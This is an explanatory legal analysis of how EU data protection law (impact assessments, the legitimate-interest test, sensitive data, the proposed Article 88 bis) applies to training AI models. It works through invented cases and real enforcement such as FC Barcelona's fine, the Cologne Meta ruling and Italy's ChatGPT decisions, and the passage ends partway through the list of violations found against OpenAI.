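For years each authority had its own forms and advice on how to write an assessment. In March 2026 the Board adopted a common form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), with a guide to filling it in. The form repeats the three listed situations and the nine criteria as tick-boxes, so the 2017 guidance is still the working standard. The form also has a space for national lists, which it doesn't replace.

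Using the template is voluntary, and a controller can analyse its risks by any method. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a public consultation running until 9 June 2026. After that, the national authorities are to adopt the template as their only form or adapt their own forms to it.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would go further by replacing the national lists with two EU-wide lists, one of processing that requires an assessment and one of processing that does not. The EDPB would draft both lists, along with a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them. The basic test of likely high risk would not change. If the compulsory list included training general-purpose models on scraped text, no AI developer could argue that its own case was an exception. Companies would have a reason to lobby for entries on the exempt list, since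 they would not need to carry out an assessment for processing listed there.

### What the assessment contains

Article 35(7) requires an impact assessment to contain at least four elements: a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures that will address those risks. The template follows roughly the same order.

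In the description, the controller lists the kinds of personal data, their sources, why it wants them, who will receive them and when it will delete them. It also traces the data through each stage, from collection to destruction, and names the equipment, software and staff involved. In Case A, the stages would include the crawl, filtering, training, testing and public use.

At the start of the form, the controller states what it has left out of the assessment and why. This statement deserves more attention than it will probably get, because a company could describe its crawl in detail and leave out later training on users' conversations, which might be the greater intrusion. The EDPB accepts that developing and deploying a model may be the same processing activity or separate ones, so a developer has some freedom to choose which stages an assessment covers. Where there are two assessments,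 a reader should look for processing that neither covers.

Projects that reuse existing data need an extra check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. In Case C, the hospital collected its records to treat patients and now wants to train a model on them. In *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the CNIL, the French regulator, says the controller should consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what people could reasonably expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards exist. The CNIL presumes that scientific research is compatible if it complies with the GDPR and nobody uses it to make decisions about the people in the data. It doesn't accept that training a model is a "statistical" purpose merely because machine learning uses statistics.

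The CNIL also advises developers who download a public dataset or buy one to check that the description gives a source, that the data didn't obviously come from a crime such as a leak, and that there is a lawful basis for any sensitive material. A developer that skips these checks may later have to explain why it trained on stolen data, such as medical files. The CNIL suggests recording the checks in the impact assessment.

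**Necessity and proportionality.** To show necessity, the controller has to show that the processing achieves its purpose and that nothing less intrusive would. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) says that the controller should give evidence, for example on the alternatives it considered. For the chatbot company, the alternatives would include a smaller crawl, licensed text and synthetic data. Training a small model on a corpus without social media and measuring how much worse the result was would be more convincing than asserting that more data is better. The controller then assesses proportionality by weighing the project's benefits against its effects on people, because even the least intrusive way to achieve a goal may not be justified.

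**Risks.** The template separates the harm that processing can cause when everything works as planned from the harm that follows when something goes wrong. For example, if a landlord asks the chatbot about a prospective tenant and receives an accurate summary of her posts about debt, she may lose the flat even though nobody has attacked the system or made a mistake. The second kind of harm has causes such as software bugs, careless employees and burglars. The controller must cover at least unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss. Engineers are used to this kind because it resembles ordinary security work, but an assessment that covers only this kind is incomplete.

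For each safeguard, the controller explains how well it works and whether it is planned, partly in place or fully operating. The controller then scores the risks again and records a decision to abandon the project, consult the authority, go ahead, or go ahead with conditions.

The AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI systems to assess effects on fundamental rights, so some organisations will have a second form to fill in. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* offers a draft questionnaire, and DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* provides a 64-page form covering both assessments.

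### An extract for the chatbot

Most methods score risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. In this invented extract for Case A, likelihood runs from 1 (remote) to 4 (almost certain), and severity runs from 1 (a nuisance) to 4 (grave or lasting harm). The company has decided to treat any score of 9 or more as high.

| What could happen | Likelihood × severity | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
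| The chatbot repeats a private person's phone number from a training page | 3 × 3 = 9 | Remove contact details before training, then test with known extraction attacks | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person | 4 × 3 = 12 | Refuse questions about private people's supposed offences, and act on complaints within a day | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| A stranger asks about a family and learns of a child's epilepsy | 2 × 4 = 8 | Leave health forums out of the crawl | 1 × 4 = 4 |
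| An intruder steals users' conversations | 2 × 4 = 8 | Encrypt them, limit staff access and delete them after 30 days | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The invented crime still scores 9 after the safeguard, so the company must find a better one, drop the project or consult the authority.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a remote chance of grave harm (1 × 4) the same score as a nuisance that is almost certain to happen (4 × 1), though few people would regard the two as equally acceptable. In a footnote, the EDPB allows a controller to treat a risk as unacceptable when the harm could be extremely serious, however unlikely it is. The company should therefore discuss the epilepsy and the stolen conversations separately, even though both have low scores.

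The "before" scores show what the EDPB's guide calls "inherent risk", which includes the effect of the measures the controller initially planned. Risk managers often use the same term for the risk without any safeguards. If the company had planned from the start to remove phone numbers, the first row could have started at 6 and the risk would never have looked high. Some planned measures may not have been implemented, so anyone reading a finished assessment should compare the scores with the column that records which safeguards are in place.

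### Who takes part, and when to do it again

The controller is responsible for the assessment, and its processors must help. If the controller has a data protection officer, an in-house or external adviser with some independence from management, it must ask for that officer's advice. The template has space for the advice and what the controller did in response, so there is a record if a manager overrules the officer. A responsible executive then approves the document.

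Article 35(9) also requires the controller to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". A hospital can consult a patients' association about its plans. The chatbot company can't ask everyone who has ever written on the web, but it could ask a consumer group, a children's charity and a few forum moderators. The words "where appropriate" give it wide discretion to consult nobody, though under the template it would have to explain that decision.

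Article 35(11) requires the controller to review its assessment at least when the risk changes. The template distinguishes changes in the processing from changes in the surrounding organisation or society. The chatbot company changes the processing if it adds a memory that carries over between conversations, or lets the model search the web for people by name. Changes outside the company can matter just as much. In 2023, researchers showed that a simple trick could make ChatGPT repeat its training data. This meant the risk from similar chatbots was higher than their developers might have assumed, even though the chatbots themselves had not changed. A company that reviews its assessment only when it releases a new model would miss this kind of change.

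### Prior consultation

If high risk remains after a controller's safeguards, the controller has to consult the supervisory authority. It sends the authority the assessment, with details of the purposes, the safeguards and who is responsible for what. The authority then has eight weeks to give any written advice, and can take another six if the case is complex. It can pause these periods while it waits for information it has requested.

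The company in Case A would have to consult the authority before the crawl if the high risk arises from collecting the data or training on it. If the risk arises only from public use, the company could perhaps train the model first and consult before launch, but the authority might then object to a model on which the company had already spent heavily.

A company with a launch date has good reason to avoid a delay of two to three months and close inspection. It can avoid both by concluding that the remaining risk isn't high. In the extract, the team would only need to lower the remaining likelihood of an invented crime from 3 to 2 to reduce the score from 9 to 6 and remove the duty to consult. The GDPR doesn't define the difference between a 2 and a 3, and the company also chose the threshold of 9. Members of an honest team could easily disagree about the score, so a regulator would have trouble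 proving that a lower one was dishonest.

### How assessments fail

The simplest failure is to start the assessment too late. Suppose the chatbot company begins it a month before launch. By then it has finished the crawl and trained the model, so it can't leave out health forums without retraining. Only output filters and a complaints address remain as options, and the company will tend to conclude that they are enough. Article 35 requires the assessment before processing begins because changes are easier to make then.

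An impact assessment can be written on time and still be too general to be useful. For example, an entry that lists "unauthorised access" as the risk and "appropriate security measures" as the safeguard could apply to almost any organisation. Engineers can't tell from this which measures to build, and inspectors have nothing specific to check.

FC Barcelona's impact assessment is a well-documented example of a weak assessment with reassuring scores. On 4 March 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a decision fining the football club €500,000 under Article 35. According to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*, the club had asked its roughly 143,000 members in 2023 to update their records. Members who did this online scanned an identity document and took a selfie while moving their head as instructed. Software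 turned the face in each image into a numerical profile and compared the two. More than 96,000 members completed the online process.

The club had analysed the risks beforehand and submitted the result to the AEPD as its impact assessment. It had rated 14 of 17 categories of risk as low and the other three as negligible. The AEPD found that the document listed a photograph among the data but did not clearly identify the facial biometrics that the software derived from it. These were the most sensitive data in the project, so the assessment was of little use for judging the risk. The club had also assumed that it would compare faces before it considered whether the processing was proportionate. It did not properly examine alternatives, although it was letting some members prove their identity at its offices. The AEPD called the analysis "clearly defective" and said that having the right headings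 did not make it an impact assessment.

The club replied that, when it designed the process, the AEPD's guidance had not treated this use of biometrics as involving specially protected data. The AEPD answered that the duty to assess processing likely to pose a high risk did not depend on whether the data was specially protected. It closed a separate charge over the club's use of specially protected data, so the fine was for the assessment alone. An organisation can therefore be fined for assessing a project poorly even when the regulator doesn't establish that the project was unlawful.

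The Spanish authority also fined the country's professional football league €1 million under Article 35 in December 2024 over biometric checks at stadium entrances, as Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL* records. It fined the airport operator Aena €10 million over facial recognition at boarding. Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain’s data watchdog* (2025) reports that Aena called the fine disproportionate and stressed that no data had leaked. But the assessment is required before the processing starts, whether or not harm follows.

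These cases come from a single country and concern biometric checks, where the sensitive data is easy to identify and a less intrusive alternative is often having a person do the check. They are good evidence that a regulator will read an assessment critically once it has one, but weaker evidence of how an authority would judge the assessment of a language model. In that case, the sensitive data is scattered over billions of pages, and the developer can say, with some justification, that nobody knows how to build an equally capable model without it.

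Secrecy makes these failures harder to notice. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to publish its assessment. The EDPB says publication may be good practice if the controller leaves out sensitive information such as security details, but the template only has a box for whether the controller intends to publish. If chatbot companies published their assessments, a researcher could see, for example, that one company had rated the risk of memorised phone numbers as remote and another had rated it as likely, and could test both models. Outsiders now usually learn about an assessment only after something has gone wrong. The public knows how FC Barcelona scored its 17 risks because three people complained and the authority published its decision.

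## Applying the legitimate-interest test to training and deployment

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, even when the controller has done an impact assessment. Without that basis, the chatbot company in Case A would have no right to crawl the web, however good its assessment. Article 6(1) lists six bases, including consent, a contract with the person and a legal obligation. Developers who train on scraped text usually rely on legitimate interest, which doesn't require anyone's permission, but the controller must pass a three-step test before it starts and record its reasoning.

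### Why developers don't ask for consent

To rely on consent, the company would have to find everyone its corpus mentions and get a clear yes from each for this particular use. The EDPB says in its draft guidelines on web scraping that this would most probably not work, since a scraper has no direct relationship with these people and can't identify them all. Trying could also make their privacy worse. To ask "marlowe77" for permission, for example, the company would first have to find out who that is by working out which small island has only one vet.

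A developer can't treat publication as consent either. According to the Board, people who post on an open page have not agreed to scraping for a purpose such as AI training just by posting. This holds even if the website has no robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. Some people don't even know that information about them is online.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest, finalised on 10 November 2026, say that a controller should neither reserve this legal basis for emergencies nor choose it because it looks less demanding than the alternatives. In practice it can be quite demanding. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a report on past cases in which most controllers fell short at the third step, the balancing of interests.

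### A lawful, precise and real interest

An interest is the broader benefit that the controller or someone else hopes to get from the processing. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB requires the interest to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Its examples include developing a conversational assistant, detecting fraud and improving threat detection in an information system. Case A is a conversational assistant, and the vulnerability finder in Case B is at least close to threat detection.

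The company in Case A could state its interest as offering the public a paid conversational assistant. "We want to advance AI" would be too vague to weigh against anyone's rights, and "we may need this text for a later product" would be speculative. Developers of general-purpose models often don't yet know how customers will use the models. The Board's scraping draft recommends that these developers instead describe the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use.

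The requirement of lawfulness covers more than data protection law. In a footnote to the Opinion, the Board mentions breaches of copyright and the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative practices. A company that scrapes data in breach of copyright could therefore fail this part of the test, however carefully it handles personal data. Otherwise, a developer that honestly describes a real product should pass.

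### Whether the model needs the data

The second step, like the impact assessment, requires the company to show that nothing less intrusive would serve its purpose. In paragraph 73 of the Opinion, the Board says that personal data is unnecessary if a model that doesn't involve any would also achieve the purpose, which gives developers a reason to consider synthetic data. Authorities should also look closely at the amount of personal data. According to the scraping draft, the GDPR's data minimisation principle doesn't forbid very large training sets, but narrowing the crawl instead of taking a wide part of the internet "may be crucial" to passing this step.

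The result of the test depends heavily on how good the alternative has to be. The Board says it must work "just as effectively". Under that standard, the company could keep forum posts in its corpus if leaving them out made the chatbot even slightly worse. A footnote to the Opinion quotes a harsher standard from Poiares Maduro, an Advocate General (a legal adviser to the Court of Justice). In a 2008 case about a German central register of foreign residents, Maduro argued that the alternative only has to "perform adequately". An Advocate General's view doesn't bind the Court, and the Board didn't adopt this one in its main text. A regulator that adopted it could reject the use of most of a web crawl, since a chatbot trained on licensed books and encyclopedias would be adequate for many purposes.

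In Case A, the company could reuse the small trial models from its impact assessment as evidence. Suppose a model trained on the full corpus scores 80 for usefulness. Leaving out social media lowers the score to 79, and leaving out news stories lowers it to 68. The company could defend using the news stories fairly easily, but it would struggle to explain why one point justifies using a billion posts about people's lives. If leaving out social media didn't lower the score at all, the posts would fail the test even under the Board's more generous wording.

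### Weighing the interest against people's rights

If the data is necessary, the company may still use it only if people's interests and rights don't override its own. The company can cite its business interests and the chatbot's usefulness to people. The opposing interests the EDPB lists are people's control over their data, their privacy and their freedom of expression. Freedom of expression is included because people may write less if they expect a machine to collect everything they write. The EDPB also counts benefits to the people concerned, such as easier access to information. But many people whose data is used for training will never use the chatbot, and the EDPB wants authorities to consider the risks to them separately from the risks to users.

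The effect on people depends on the type of data, how many people it covers, whether children are among them and what could happen later, including misuse of the model. Financial and location data can cause serious harm even though the law doesn't class them as special categories. The scraping draft adds a difficulty specific to AI, that of removing a person's data from a trained model.

People's reasonable expectations play a large part in the test. Suppose the woman who wrote about her son's epilepsy had written only about her garden. The Board would say that she could expect a developer to collect her posts if the forum was open to everyone, didn't block crawlers and told users that others might scrape their posts, but not if it blocked crawlers and stated that it didn't allow AI training. Collecting a post about her son is harder to justify in either case, because the Board's rule of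 thumb is that people who make their own data public are more likely to expect others to use it, and the boy didn't publish anything.

The legitimate-interest test is also hard to apply to old posts. Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, the test takes into account what people could expect when the controller collects their data. The company could argue that anyone who leaves a 2009 post online in 2026 knows what crawlers do, but many authors have forgotten the post or lost the password.

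A privacy policy doesn't settle what people expect on its own, and almost nobody whose data is in the corpus will read the company's. The scraping draft allows a developer to skip individual notices when they would take disproportionate effort, as with twenty years of forum posts by people it can't contact. The developer must then publish the information, naming its sources as fully as it can. In a contrasting example, a developer tunes a model on recent posts by a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses. The Board says this developer should inform each of them.

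### Safeguards that can change the result

If people's interests would otherwise outweigh the company's at the balancing step, the company can add safeguards to reduce the effect on them. These count in its favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The Board suggests replacing real names with fake ones, leaving time between collection and training, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. Developers can also invite people to report personal data that a model has memorised.

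Companies can't always tell which measures count as extra safeguards and which are compulsory. In 2024 the Board listed respecting robots.txt as a possible extra safeguard, but its 2026 draft also lists it under data minimisation, which is compulsory. A company might therefore get no credit for obeying the file, although ignoring it would certainly count against the company.

The draft gives an example near each extreme. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra protection for the data or against malicious use, can't rely on legitimate interest. A company building a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only open sources where people have clearly made their own content public, respects copyright, limits memorisation and problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights, and discloses its sources.

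Case A falls between these examples. It doesn't meet the conditions of the favourable example because the company's corpus includes news stories and staff pages, which are often written by someone other than the person they describe. The company would probably fail the test without safeguards, but it has a respectable argument if it adopts good ones. The following facts could change the result.

| Change to Case A | Likely effect |
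|---|---|
| The company collects pages that are visible only after logging in | Much harder to justify, because the authors chose a limited audience |
| It replaces names and email addresses with fake ones before training | A substantial help, since a chatbot seldom needs a forum user's real name |
| It waits three months before training and accepts every opt-out | Some help, but only for people who hear about the crawl |
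| It crawls a social network used mainly by children | Probably fails for those pages |
| It advertises the chatbot as a way to research private individuals | Probably fails, because the harm becomes part of the product |

The draft isn't final. Its public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026). The article also reports that the Dutch authority found in 2025 that most generative models don't comply with the law because of how developers scrape data.

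Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the Board for admitting practical difficulties without always adjusting its requirements to them. The criticism has some merit, since the Board concedes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can account for data whose contents it can't fully know, but still requires the developer to do so. However, relaxing the duty would reward developers for knowing as little as possible about their training data.

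The company must apply the test again when it deploys the chatbot. Its users know they are dealing with the company, so it can easily inform them and offer choices. But if it uses their conversations to improve the model for everyone, it is doing more than answering the user. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could override users' rights given the scale of Meta's processing, especially where the user was a child. The people users write about, such as a boss or a former spouse, have no relationship with the company.

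### Sensitive data collected by accident

Legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process special categories of data, such as health data. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing them unless a separate exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", so it might cover a man who writes openly about his own depression, but it wouldn't cover a boy whose mother posts about his epilepsy.

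A large crawl will collect some health data whatever the company does. In its scraping draft, the EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines, for a solution. The Court held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In effect, the operator didn't have to check the whole web in advance but had to act when someone asked it to remove a link.

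The Board thinks that this reasoning can apply to AI training under four conditions:

- the processing is similar in relevant ways to what a search engine does
- the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite its efforts to avoid it
- it is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether and how far the data is sensitive
- the developer does what it can to stop the sensitive data from spreading

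The developer's duties continue through the life of the model. It must filter the crawl, exclude sites that by their nature hold sensitive data, and delete any such data it later finds in the dataset. It must also test whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the model, filter the model's answers, and keep monitoring them after launch. The Board expects developers to consider methods for making a model "unlearn" specific data once those methods become reliable.

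In Case A, the result depends on where the mother wrote her post. If it was on a gardening forum, the company collected it by accident and might benefit from the search-engine reasoning. If it was on a forum for parents of children with epilepsy, the company should have left out the whole site. Either way, if the family gives a plausible reason to think the post contains health data, the company should delete it from its dataset.

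The comparison with search engines is convincing for collection, since both businesses copy huge numbers of pages that others wrote. It is weaker for removal, because a search engine can drop a link without changing anything else, whereas a chatbot company may have only an output filter to stop its model from revealing a memorised diagnosis. The Board warns that the judgment is not a general exemption, and it doesn't say that any particular model qualifies.

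### Meta's training plans in Cologne

A German court applied the legitimate-interest test to AI training in May 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had told users in June 2024 that it planned to train its Llama models on their content. The privacy organisation noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and the Irish DPC, Meta's lead authority, asked the company to wait. According to Freshfields (2025), Meta then added safeguards and announced that it would start training with public posts and comments by adults on 27 May 2025, about a year later than planned.

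Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for an injunction on 12 May. According to the copy of the judgment it published, it argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary and proportionate. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May.

The judges found that developing AI was a legitimate purpose and that Meta couldn't achieve it by less intrusive means, because training requires large amounts of data. In the balancing, they gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* lists these as its 2024 announcement, the notice of the right to object and the delay before training. Meta had also taken steps to make individuals harder to identify. The court held that Meta's interest prevailed even though the posts could include sensitive data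 and information about minors. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that the decision allows Meta to train on sensitive information that users have shared publicly.

Lawyers disagreed about the decision. Freshfields wrote that the court had dismissed the application "convincingly", and Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025) said the decision offered reference points for any company that trains on user data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "unbelievable", according to heise online.

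In the most detailed criticism, *AI hot mess*, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) objects that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta product director as if they were formal affirmations, in which lying is punishable under German law. The court also gave great weight to a one-page DPC press release from the night before the hearing, which cited no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the six-hour hearing told Pesch that the judges had leaned towards the opposite ruling during it. One of them was involved on the plaintiff's side, and the three-page official minutes don't record the discussion, so outsiders can't easily check this account.

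Pesch also reports that during the hearing, Hamburg's data protection commissioner abandoned the view that language models contain no personal data. The commissioner announced urgent proceedings against Meta, then dropped them after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position. The DPC had left the training open to further review, asking Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

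The range of data involved may also have been broader than it looked in May. Meta's privacy policy of 27 May referred to training on data from third parties, which its announcements hadn't mentioned, and by September its objection form covered people's interactions with its AI, whether public or not. These details matter more than any of the court's general remarks about AI, because a balancing exercise is unreliable if the data is described inaccurately.

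The judgment is final, as Loschelder (2025) notes, but it came from urgent proceedings and doesn't bind other courts. A Dutch foundation then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. The court dismissed the case in August 2025 because it wasn't urgent enough, without ruling on whether the training was lawful.

The company in Case A should be careful about relying on the Cologne decision. Meta used posts from its own platforms, so it could notify its users and give them a form to object. A company that scrapes other people's websites has no such channel, so its argument at the balancing step is weaker.

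### What follows if the training was unlawful

When an authority finds that a model was trained unlawfully, its options include fines, a temporary limit on processing and deletion of the unlawful part of the dataset, according to paragraph 114 of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. If partial deletion isn't possible, the authority may order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. The EDPB cites no case there of an authority ordering a model's deletion.

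Any such order must be proportionate. The authority can consider the seriousness of the breach, the risk to people, the volume of personal data, the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Suppose the company in Case A had a corpus of two billion pages, including two million pages of health data that it collected unlawfully. An order to delete those two million pages and retrain would be easier to defend than an order to destroy the model and the entire corpus. If the company had collected most of the corpus unlawfully, destroying both would be much easier to justify.

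Whether someone may keep using the model depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. The Board considers three scenarios.

In Case A, the same company trains and deploys a model that contains personal data. The authority has to decide whether training and deployment have separate purposes and how far the original breach affects deployment. If the company also relies on legitimate interest for deployment, the breach counts in the new balancing test, partly because people may not expect a company to keep using data it had no right to collect. An order to delete the data would also prevent the company from using it later.

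**Another company uses a model that contains personal data.** This is probably the situation in Case B, where the company built its vulnerability finder from someone else's model. The company must make an appropriate check that the original developer didn't break the law, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The Board expects a more thorough check when the new use poses more risk to the people in the training data. An internal coding tool should therefore need less investigation than a public chatbot, but the company can't ignore a published decision against the original developer.

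**The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If the model passes the anonymity test and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make it unlawful. The hospital in Case C might be in this position if it trained its classifier without a valid legal basis. It would still need a legal basis to process each new patient's data.

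This last scenario could encourage developers to train a model unlawfully and anonymise it afterwards. The Board reduces that incentive by confirming that authorities can still punish the original training and impose corrective measures on it. A developer would also have to prove that the model is anonymous, which is easier for small classifiers than for large language models, so the incentive is stronger for developers of small classifiers.

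### The proposed Article 88 bis

The EU may soon write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as Article 88c, part of the Digital Omnibus. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the idea if lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). Member governments explicitly opposed the article in their April draft.

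Ireland revived the clause, now called Article 88 bis, after taking over the Council presidency. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a September statement, the European teachers' union federation ETUCE objected to a leaked Irish text that included it. Member governments accepted the clause on 21 October as part of their negotiating position.

According to KIberblick's summary, the article would let controllers rely on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to process personal data for developing and operating AI. Developers could keep sensitive data only if it remained unintentionally, and they would have to delete it when they found it. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This is close to what the EDPB's scraping draft already recommends.

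The Commission's version would have given people an unconditional right to object. The Council's text refers to the existing right in Article 21, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. If that reference replaces the Commission's right, objectors will be worse off. But KIberblick reports that the Council would apply safeguards and the Article 21 right to AI processing on any legal basis. Article 21 doesn't currently cover processing based on consent or a contract.

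In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that the proposed article would presume that a company's interest in AI overrides people's rights, including the rights of people who have never used its products and whose data is decades old. It also says that the references to Article 21 and to Article 24, the controller's general duty to put the law's requirements into practice, add nothing, because those rules apply anyway. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), noyb's founder, Max Schrems, similarly warned that anything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game".

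The main disagreement is over whether the balancing test still applies. KIberblick says it does, because the test is part of Article 6(1)(f), and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* also describes Article 6 as the continuing legal basis. This is the more natural reading, since the clause refers to that provision. But noyb's concern has some basis, because courts usually assume that lawmakers add an article for a reason, and a company could argue that the reason was to settle the balance in favour of AI. In Case A, the company would face nearly the same test as now under the first reading, while the second would make it much harder for anyone to stop the crawl.

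Supporters of the change want legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest but can't be sure that every national authority and court will accept it, and an express rule would reduce that uncertainty. In June, when the governments' draft still left the clause out, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the draft for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which don't bind as an article does. In response to the economic argument for the change, noyb says the largest American companies would gain most because they already hold the most data about Europeans.

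Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. Such staff would have to apply the rule, but a small sample from one industry is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but the vote covered the whole package, so their votes don't by themselves show opposition to the AI clause. Germany's reported objections were mostly about other parts. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* says that Germany wanted a prior assessment of the cookie changes and a shorter period before websites could ask users for consent again, while KIberblick mentions weak protection of trade secrets. noyb describes Germany as a supporter, which conflicts with the reported vote,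 though Germany could have accepted the AI clause and still rejected the package.

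## What regulators did about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority, and it had not written an impact assessment or recorded a legal basis for training. European regulators therefore began to examine ChatGPT only after millions of people were using it, and Italy's Garante was the first to act.

### A leak of chat titles

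On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source library made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's conversations, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The bug also exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. It affected about 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day.

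Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must normally report a breach to the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI reported this breach to the Irish DPC in time and expected the DPC to tell the other authorities. OpenAI was about to open an Irish subsidiary, which was established on 24 March, one day after the report. Until it had an EU establishment, however, it had to notify the authority of every country with affected users. The Garante learned of the leak from the press.

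The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante had used the same power against the companion chatbot Replika the month before. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

The Garante based its order on four grounds, none of which was the leak. OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was collecting their data, it had no apparent legal basis for training on the data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. A bug that affected 440 people in Italy thus led the Garante to examine a very different data protection issue, namely how OpenAI had trained its models on text about potentially the whole population.

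### Nine conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show users a link to it before they registered. It had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and if it relied on legitimate interest, it had to let users keep their conversations out of training. It also had to ask all users their age.

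The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the Garante, and propose a proper age verification system by 31 May.

OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI had published the notice, created an online form for objections and deletion requests, and chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. It also required new users to enter a date of birth, turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent. Because a child could enter a false date, OpenAI hired an outside company, Yoti, in September to check ages from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti's estimates from selfies were off by 1.79 years on average, which is accurate enough to tell a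 child from an adult but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

Correcting false statements about people was the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI said it would try to correct a false statement by training the model further and, if that failed, would block the person's information from ChatGPT's answers. If a man complained that ChatGPT had his job wrong, it might therefore stop saying anything about him.

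The Garante allowed ChatGPT to return without deciding whether the training had been lawful. It told OpenAI to choose either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis. It did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain a model.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban and pressure from other authorities with changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. That claim is probably too strong, since OpenAI and its lawyers had started work on an impact assessment in January 2023, and the company had mentioned legitimate interest in its privacy policy two weeks before the order. But OpenAI conceded at a later hearing that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out of training until the Garante intervened. Non-users are the large majority of the people in a web corpus, so giving them an opt-out was the most valuable change.

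### The €15 million decision

While OpenAI worked through the conditions, the Garante continued its investigation. It filed formal charges on 26 January 2024, held a hearing in April and adopted its final decision on 2 November. It published the decision on 20 December, three days after the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024.

In its answers, OpenAI said that more than 99% of the text for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that the rest was licensed or produced internally. It said it had removed duplicates and excluded sites that mainly collect personal information, but could not exclude personal information altogether because the models needed it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

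OpenAI argued that the GDPR had not applied when it collected this text, because it had no office in the EU and offered nothing to people there. It said the law began to apply only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it. The Garante rejected this second claim. It held that the GDPR applied from the day of the launch, 30 November 2022, because the test is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world. The Garante dated the earliest violations to that day and did not penalise anything OpenAI had done before it.

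It found five violations:

- OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Garante.
- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before the launch.
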